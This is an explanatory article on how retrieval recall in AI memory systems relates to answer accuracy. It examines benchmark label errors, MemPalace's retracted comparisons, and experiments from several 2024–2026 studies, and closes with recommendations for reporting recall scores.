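Labels can also point to a message that doesn't contain the answer. One LoCoMo answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but Penfield Labs found that the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and includes a photo caption about a red sports car. The car's name appears in a search string that the annotators used to find the photo, which memory systems never receive. A retriever can therefore return the labeled message and score 100% recall on a question that nobody could answer from it. In another 24 questions, the answer key attributes a remark to the wrong speaker.

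The 6.4% error rate Penfield Labs found applies to the reference answers, not the evidence labels. These errors directly affect judged sufficiency, however, because the judge checks the retrieved text against the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, a perfect set of evidence looks insufficient.

MemBench, another memory benchmark, has a more basic fault. It identifies the evidence for each question by turn number, but afx-team, a project that uses the benchmark, reports that turns are numbered in two different ways, depending on the question category. The project's developers count a hit if a retrieved turn matches under either numbering. This avoids marking correct retrievals as misses, but it also makes wrong turns more likely to count as hits.

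### MemPalace's 96.6%

One of these scores appeared in an announcement on 6 April 2026, when Ben Sigman, who runs a bitcoin lending company, introduced an open-source memory system he had built with the actress Milla Jovovich. The announcement claimed the "first perfect score ever recorded" on LongMemEval and got 1.5 million impressions, according to HackerNoon's *Resident Evil Star Milla Jovovich Shipped an AI Memory System*.

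MemPalace stores conversations word for word and files them under "wings" and "rooms". Its best-known score, 96.6% on LongMemEval-S, comes from a mode that uses no language model and writes no answers. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) identifies this score as an any-hit rate, meaning that for 96.6% of the questions, at least one gold session was among the top five retrieved.

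The figure is genuine, and others have reproduced it, but the palace contributes little to it. Dey and Viradecha attribute it to storing the full text and searching it with a standard embedding model, and report 89.4% for a mode that uses the rooms. The figure also isn't unusually high for this metric, since memini lists 97.6% for a BM25 search on the same 500 questions.

MemPalace's *MemPal Benchmark Results* (2026) reports an any-hit rate of 98.5% for questions that need several sessions and 95.7% for questions about something the user said in one session. Combining sessions should be harder, but the any-hit rate is forgiving because it requires retrieving only one of them, which may explain the higher score. The two question types had only five misses between them, so the difference fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

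The larger problem was the comparison with other systems. An early version of the project's documentation, preserved in a copy of MemPalace's *Benchmarks*, listed these figures in one column under the heading "LongMemEval R@5". The table's last column follows the project's later notes.

| System | Figure in the "R@5" column | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| MemPalace, with a language model as reranker | 100% | Any-hit rate |
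| Supermemory ASMR | about 99% | Answer accuracy of an experimental group of agents |
| MemPalace, no language model | 96.6% | Any-hit rate |
| Mastra | 94.87% | Answer accuracy with GPT-5-mini |
| Hindsight | 91.4% | Unverified |
| Mem0 | about 85% | No published source |

Mastra's system had to find the evidence and answer correctly, while MemPalace only had to include one relevant session among the five it returned. Dey and Viradecha put MemPalace's answer accuracy on LongMemEval at about 67%, which is comparable to Mastra's 94.87% only if both runs used similar answering models.

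The 100% score also had a weakness in that the developers had looked at the last three questions the system got wrong and written a fix for each, which they called "teaching to the test" in their benchmark log. They later reported 98.4% on 450 questions kept apart from tuning. But they described that split in the log as a remedy for earlier tuning, and they had already made improvements by studying failures on the full set, so the 450 questions were not entirely new to the system.

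MemPalace also claimed 100% on LoCoMo, with k = 50. LoCoMo's conversations have between 19 and 32 sessions, so the search returned every session and its recall was guaranteed to be 100%. A language model then picked out the relevant ones. With k = 10 and no reranking, the basic version scored 60.3% and a hybrid version 88.9%. The 60.3% is a weak result, because 10 sessions chosen at random would include a single gold session about 31% to 53% of the time.

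The developers corrected most of this quickly. On 7 April they withdrew several other claims, including one of "lossless" compression. On 14 April, after an outside audit, they removed the tables that mixed the two measures. MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026) gives the reason: "a system can have 100% retrieval recall and 40% QA accuracy". They also removed the LoCoMo result, saying it measured a model's reading comprehension, not retrieval. The project's front page now labels the 96.6% as retrieval recall and doesn't compare it with other systems. It still calls the measure "R@5" without explaining that retrieving one gold session is enough to count as a success.

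The mistaken comparison of recall with answer accuracy appeared again after the correction. Dey and Viradecha describe the error in their paper and say that their own table uses R@5 throughout, but its R@5 column includes the same two answer-accuracy figures, 94.9% for Mastra and about 99% for Supermemory.

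## How closely recall tracks answer accuracy

A developer who raises recall by ten points wants to know how many more answers will be right. Rearranging the accuracy formula gives an estimate:

accuracy = g + s · (r − g)

Accuracy depends on the share s of questions with a sufficient retrieved set, the model's accuracy r on those questions, and its accuracy g on the rest. If r and g stay the same, each extra percentage point of s adds r − g percentage points of accuracy. With r = 0.9 and g = 0.1, raising s by ten points raises accuracy by eight. Recall tracks accuracy less closely if a new search method also changes r or g, or if the recall score is a poor measure of s.

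### Nine combinations of writing and searching

Some of the best evidence for a close link comes from Yuan and colleagues, who combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. They tested all nine combinations on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, with GPT-5-mini writing each answer from five retrieved records. The table shows accuracy, with retrieval precision in brackets.

| Stored text | BM25 | Embedding search | Hybrid search with reranker |
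|---|---|---|---|
| Original chunks | 59.2% (14.8%) | 77.9% (25.5%) | 81.1% (29.4%) |
| Extracted facts | 49.4% (10.6%) | 72.2% (21.2%) | 77.3% (27.7%) |
| Session summaries | 62.7% (17.1%) | 70.1% (21.8%) | 73.3% (22.3%) |
| Average accuracy | 57.1% | 73.4% | 77.2% |

Precision and answer accuracy have a linear correlation of 0.98. This result also bears on recall because every search returned five records, so precision could rise only if the search found more relevant ones, which also raises recall for a given store. The precision figures look low because most questions have few relevant records.

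Retrieval failures, which here include details lost when memories were written, accounted for 11–46% of questions, depending on the combination, while utilization failures stayed between 4% and 8%. In every combination, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 88–92% of the questions that were not retrieval failures. The formula requires a near-constant rate like this for recall to track accuracy closely. But the rate is partly a product of the definitions, since a correct answer never counts as a retrieval failure, even if the model guessed it.

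The nine averages cover the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the pattern. But averages can't show whether finding the evidence for a particular question leads to a correct answer. The three BM25 results are also much lower than most of the others, and this wider range can raise the correlation. Without them it is 0.94, still high. A bigger limitation is that a single model wrote all the answers, so the correlation might differ with another model.

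The relevance labels probably make the link between recall and answer accuracy look closer than it would with ordinary recall. The judge saw the correct answer when labelling records, which favours records that contain the answer over those that are only about the right event.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters much more than how the stored text is written. They report differences of 14–23 points between search methods and 3–8 points between ways of writing, but their accuracy figures give 11–28 and 8–13 points. Most of the difference between search methods comes from BM25's poor results. Moving from embedding search to hybrid search added only 3–5 points, less than the 8 points between the best and worst stored text under either method.

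How closely recall appears to track answer quality also depends on how researchers grade the answers. Average accuracy was 20 points higher with hybrid search than with BM25, but the average word-overlap score rose only from 0.168 to 0.221.

### One fact per question

The link is almost exact in a synthetic test by Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*. The memory system reads ten short facts with the same wording, keeps the last five and passes three to FLAN-T5-large, a small language model. Each question needs one fact. These counts follow from the published percentages for 300 questions:

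| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Needed fact retrieved | 104 | 38 |
| Needed fact not retrieved | 5 | 153 |

The model answered 73% of questions correctly when it had the fact and 3% when it didn't. In three other setups, including one with all ten facts in the prompt, its accuracy when it had the fact stayed between 70.7% and 74.7%. Overall accuracy was therefore always about three quarters of recall, and it was zero with no memory.

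Huang's test removes most of the factors that could weaken the link between recall and answer accuracy. One record is always enough to answer a question, the model can't guess the invented values, and nine irrelevant facts lower accuracy by only one point. The system had discarded most or all of the missing facts to make room. This is a storage failure rather than a retrieval failure, but the answering model lacks the fact either way.

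### Higher recall with longer records

Wu and colleagues published an early result on real search methods in 2024. On LongMemEval-M, they added extracted facts to the keys that the search compares with the question. They report average relative improvements of 9.4% in recall and 5.4% in accuracy. In percentage points, recall rose by about 6.5 and accuracy by about 3.2, or about half a point of accuracy for each point of recall.

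The average hides a large difference between short and long records. In each row below, the three models received the same retrieved text.

| Retrieved text | Recall | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds, original keys | 58.2% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 51.8% |
| 10 rounds, keys with facts | 78.4% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 57.2% |
| 5 sessions, original keys | 70.6% | 67.0% | 59.2% | 52.4% |
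| 10 sessions, keys with facts | 86.2% | 70.0% | 58.4% | 49.0% |

When the retrieved units were rounds, accuracy rose by 5 to 11 points as recall rose by 20. With whole sessions, recall rose by 16 points, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose by three points and both Llama models became less accurate. Retrieving ten sessions gave the highest recall in the table, but all three models were more accurate with ten rounds.

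This is partly because high recall is easier to achieve for sessions than for rounds, and partly because of the amount of text retrieved. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest model's accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 3,000 retrieved tokens, while GPT-4o kept improving beyond 20,000. Retrieving ten sessions raises s but lowers r, and for a weak model the loss can be larger than the gain. Newer models handle long prompts better, so they can probably take more text before this happens.

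### High recall and poor answers

In UTILMEM, Qing and colleagues' benchmark of plans, summaries and analyses, answer quality rises with recall in all five subject areas. However, many answers are poor even when recall is high. When the search had found at least 80% of the evidence sessions, 53% of the mental wellness answers and 29% of the document analyses scored 6 or below on the judges' scale from 1 to 10, meaning they were clearly worse than the reference answer.

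Counting every level of recall, about 62% of mental-wellness answers and 53% of document analyses from the same kind of search scored 6 or below. High recall was therefore associated with a much lower rate of poor document analyses but only a modestly lower rate of poor mental-wellness answers.

The remaining poor answers can't all be attributed to the answering model. A search with 80% recall may have missed one relevant session in five, and a plan that ignores a whole session should score lower. The retrieved text also contained distractors. There is no single best plan for someone's mental wellness, so a judge may mark down a reasonable answer because it differs from the reference.

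The way UTILMEM was built should, if anything, strengthen the link between recall and answer accuracy. Qing and colleagues kept a question only if the answer got worse when they removed some of the evidence sessions, and still worse when they removed more. UTILMEM therefore has few questions that a model could answer equally well without the evidence.

### A replay with ten more messages

Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko had gpt-oss-120b answer REALTALK's 108 multi-hop questions twice, first using results from a plain search and then using results from EviCover, their more elaborate system. Evidence recall rose from 34.9% to 37.9%. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 61.1% to 62.0%, a change with a 95% confidence interval of −5.8 to +7.4 percentage points.

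This is weak evidence that recall doesn't matter, because EviCover delivered only ten more supporting messages and two more complete sets. With EviCover, 89.5% of answers were at least partly correct when the set was complete, compared with 71.4% when it wasn't. Even if completeness caused that whole difference, two more complete sets would raise the overall rate by only 0.3 points, which is too small a change to detect with 108 questions.

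Accuracy is also hard to interpret because the judge can accept a reply that declines to answer. Such replies made up 31 of the 66 accepted answers with the plain search and 35 of the 67 with EviCover, so the number of fully correct answers fell from 35 to 32 with EviCover. If the retriever misses the evidence and the model says it can't tell, the judge may accept the reply, which is fair to the model but hides the retrieval failure.

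### More evidence, fewer right answers

On LongMemEval-S, the search with higher recall led to fewer correct answers. The table adds answer accuracy, with the same answering model, to Li and colleagues' comparison of a plain embedding search and a plain word search.

| Method | Any-hit rate | Sets judged sufficient | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search ("A-Mem") | 82.2% | 38% | 68.6% |
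| Word search ("Mem0") | 64.8% | 48% | 72.4% |

The contrast is sharpest on questions that need several sessions. The embedding search found at least one marked message for 82.0% of these questions, compared with 53.4% for the word search, but accuracy was lower with the embedding search (54.1%) than with the word search (60.9%). The word search also had a higher share of sets judged sufficient.

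Li and colleagues report all three figures for seven methods. On LongMemEval-S, the correlation with accuracy is 0.52 for the any-hit rate and 0.88 for sufficiency. The word search accounts for most of that gap, and without it the any-hit correlation rises to 0.87. On LoCoMo, both measures correlate with accuracy at about 0.98 or higher. One message often holds all the marked evidence for a LoCoMo question, so an any-hit is nearly as good as a complete set. Seven related methods are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern suggests that the any-hit rate is most misleading on questions that need several records.

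There is also reason to doubt the reversal itself. A third method, CoM, has exactly the same accuracy as the embedding search, both overall and on every type of question listed, although its any-hit rate and sufficiency differ. This could be a coincidence, since both methods begin with an embedding search, but it could also be a copying error. Someone should rerun the comparison before relying on it.

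### The missing 47%

The word search's figures look odd in the accuracy formula. Suppose the model answered every question with a sufficient set correctly, so that r = 1. Its accuracy on the rest would then be

g = (0.724 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.47

A lower r would raise g, to 56% if r were 0.9, for example. So if both rates describe the same questions, the judge must have accepted answers to at least 47% of the questions with insufficient evidence.

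That rate is too high to come from guessing. In *The Geometry of Agent Memory* (Zhechev, Ralev and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answered only about 10% of LongMemEval questions correctly when given 15 memories chosen at random from the store. Partial evidence makes a lucky answer more likely than random memories do, but guessing would hardly succeed in half of all cases.

The 30 false-premise questions, which make up 6% of the benchmark, explain some of the gap because a model can correctly decline to answer them without any evidence. Even if the judges called all 30 sets insufficient and the model declined every time, it would still have answered 40% of the other insufficient cases correctly.

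The undecided sets, which the sufficiency rate leaves out, probably explain little of g. For g to be only 10%, the true share of sufficient sets would have to be 69% instead of 48%. That would require the judges to have left 41% of the sets undecided and all of those to be sufficient. This is unlikely, because the judges left no sets undecided for three of the methods in the original LoCoMo comparison.

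Sampling error may matter more, since the sufficiency rates for LongMemEval-S may come from a smaller sample. If that sample had 100 questions, the true sufficiency rate could plausibly be as high as 58%, and g would then be at least 34%.

The two judges' different standards probably explain much of the rest. The sufficiency judge requires support for the complete answer, including every necessary fact, link and date. The answer judge is told to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". A set that supports only half of a list is therefore judged insufficient, but an answer that gives that half may still pass. The different standards can't easily explain why the problem is so much larger on LongMemEval-S than on LoCoMo, where the same calculation for the word search gives a minimum of 25%.

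The 47% therefore more likely reflects mismatched measures than a model that answers half the questions without the evidence. Counting right and wrong answers separately for the sufficient and insufficient sets would resolve most of the uncertainty.

*BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has a breakdown of that kind, but by how many of the gold memories the system retrieved instead of by judged sufficiency. On 325 health-related questions from RealMem, answers using A-MEM were perfect 5% of the time when it retrieved none of the gold memories, 57% when it retrieved some and 89% when it retrieved all. But even with none of the gold memories, answers were perfect 33% of the time using Mem0 (listed as MemZero) and 27% using LightMem.

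These rates are plausible for RealMem because many of its questions ask for advice, and general knowledge can help answer them. The systems may also have retrieved useful records that the benchmark's labels don't include. Either way, g can differ widely between memory systems, and comparing only their recall would not show this.

### Easy questions and hard questions

The *BioMem* figures don't prove that retrieving the remaining memories would raise A-MEM's success rate from 57% to 89%, because, as Li, Xiao and colleagues point out, the groups contain different questions. When a question combines six episodes, finding the relevant memories and answering correctly are both harder than when it asks about one plainly stated fact. Recall and accuracy would therefore be correlated even if the missing memories had no effect on the answer.

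Zhechev and colleagues trained a classifier that used measurements of the stored memories, such as how similar the nearest one was to the question, to predict whether an answer would be right. It ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 64.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the question's type, length and embedding did so 65.5% of the time.

Differences between systems were a second confounder. A classifier given the question and which of five systems had answered it scored 0.679. Adding the memory measurements raised this to 0.681, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. For questions about something the assistant had said, the memory measurements alone scored 0.841, but a classifier given only the system's identity scored 0.826. One system made 41 of the 73 errors on these questions, and another made none.

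*MemLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, reports that four agents with very different search methods all failed on the same 52% of questions. This is a cruder sign of the same problem, and some of those questions may be hard for any search method or any small answering model.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct test keeps the question, the store and the answering model fixed and changes only the retrieved records. Zhechev and colleagues did this with one of their systems, giving the model 15 memories each time:

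| Memories in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own search | 73.8% | 82.2% |
| Most similar to the question | 75.2% | 79.0% |
| Random | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| Least similar to the question | 6.8% | 6.0% |

Every row uses the same questions, so the choice of records, not question difficulty, caused the gap of more than 60 points between relevant and random memories. Of the two good searches, the system's own was better for GPT-4o and slightly worse for GPT-4o-mini. Large differences in retrieval will affect accuracy with almost any model, but the effect of small ones may depend on the model.

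The reverse experiment keeps the retrieved records fixed and changes how a model uses them. Wu and colleagues did this by giving three models the same text. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko changed only the instructions, letting the model add one short, supported reason to its answer and requiring it to cite its evidence. Fully correct answers rose from 32 to 36, but accepted refusals fell from 35 to 24. The share of accepted answers therefore dropped from 62.0% to 55.6%, a larger change than their new search produced.

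*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) reports that limiting each search to the right section of the store was associated with accuracy gains of 5.3 to 6.8 points for three answering models. The limit excludes records that belong to another person or project, but it also changed recall. The paper therefore calls the comparison observational and doesn't attribute the gain to the removal of unsuitable records alone.

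### What an oracle run can show

An oracle run, which gives the answering model exactly the gold evidence, estimates r without distractors and so shows how much accuracy better retrieval could add. MemDerive's oracle accuracy was 96%, so most of the lower scores were almost certainly due to the input the model received. Wu and colleagues measured oracle accuracies of 92.4% for GPT-4o, 84.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and 71.0% for the 8B model. Better retrieval alone is therefore unlikely to bring the 8B model to 90% on that benchmark.

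GPT-4o's accuracy fell 28 points, to 64.0%, when it received the whole LongMemEval-S history instead of only the evidence. Recall is 100% in both conditions, so the drop depended on how much irrelevant text came with the evidence. An oracle run therefore measures the combined benefit of perfect recall and perfect precision, and a search that improves only recall will raise accuracy by less.

Oracle runs also help resolve an apparent conflict about which failures are more common. In all nine of Yuan and colleagues' combinations, retrieval failures were 2 to 12 times as common as utilization failures. But in *MemTrace: Probing What Final Accuracy Misses in Long-Term Memory* (unrelated to Deng and colleagues' tracing tool of the same name), Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main problem is using evidence, not retrieving it. In a sample of 300 questions, they found 220 failures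 in which the evidence was reachable and only 21 in which it wasn't.

Much of the disagreement comes from their definition of "reachable". They counted evidence as reachable if a separate embedding search found the session that contained it. The memory system under test might never have returned that session, or might have returned a record from it that lacked the needed detail. Yuan and colleagues would call many of these cases retrieval failures.

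For each of 13 systems, Long, Chen and colleagues then took the questions the system had failed despite reachable evidence and gave them to GPT-4o-mini with the gold evidence. It answered 80–84% of them correctly. This suggests that, in systems that search a store, many of the supposed failures to use evidence happened because the model didn't have the evidence in a usable form. The three models that read the whole history did have the evidence and still failed on at least 80% of the questions for which it was reachable, so their failures can fairly be described as failures to use evidence.

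Systems can answer incorrectly even with the evidence in the prompt. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya had three annotators label the results of a system based on Qwen3-32B for all 500 LongMemEval questions. The system sometimes made up an answer even though the right one was in its context. The share of errors due to retrieval also varies between systems. *MemLens* attributes most of one agent's errors to retrieval, but finds that Mem0 and another agent mostly failed after retrieving the evidence.

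### Removing a single record

An oracle run shows what all the evidence is worth together. To find out what one record is worth, a researcher can remove it from the retrieved set and ask the question again:

effect of record i = P(correct | E) − P(correct | E without i)

Here E is the retrieved set and P is the share of correct answers over repeated runs. The runs are repeated because answers vary by chance, as the reruns by Fang and colleagues showed. In the satay example, removing the record about the sister's peanut allergy should change the answer from a warning to a recommendation, while removing the one about the car should not change it.

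Removing one retrieved record at a time can understate the value of repeated evidence. If a user mentioned an allergy in both March and May, and the retriever returned both records, removing either one would not affect the answer. Only removing both would show that the answer depends on them.

The removal test that Qing and colleagues used to choose UTILMEM's questions is coarser, because it removes about half of the evidence sessions in two random steps. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every session is necessary. The test shows that the answer depends on the evidence as a group, which is enough for choosing questions but not for measuring the effect of missing one record.

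### What to publish with a recall score

*Personalize-then-Store* (2026) is a good example of how to report results because it shows at which step each failure occurs. For each fact that a memory system should know, it checks whether the fact is still in the store, whether a search returns it in the top five, and whether the model answers correctly from those five records. All three checks use the same fact and the same state of the store. Readers can't trace failures this way when recall and accuracy are measured on different sets of questions.

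The most useful addition to a recall score is the table used above for Huang's test, which counts right and wrong answers with and without the needed evidence. For questions that need several records, "with the evidence" should mean a complete or sufficient set, not a single hit. The four counts give s, r and g directly and would expose a mismatch like the 47%. They should also be reported separately for questions that need one record and questions that need several, since an average can hide a system's failure on nearly all the questions that need several.

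Two control runs make the counts easier to interpret. A run with no memory shows how many questions the model can answer from general knowledge or by guessing. An oracle run, which gives the model the right evidence, shows how many it still gets wrong. Refusals need their own column, split between questions the history can't answer and questions whose evidence the retriever missed.

A reader also needs to know the recall measure, the value of k, the record size, the answering model and the judge's instructions. Changing any one of these can shift a score by more than the gap between two competing systems.
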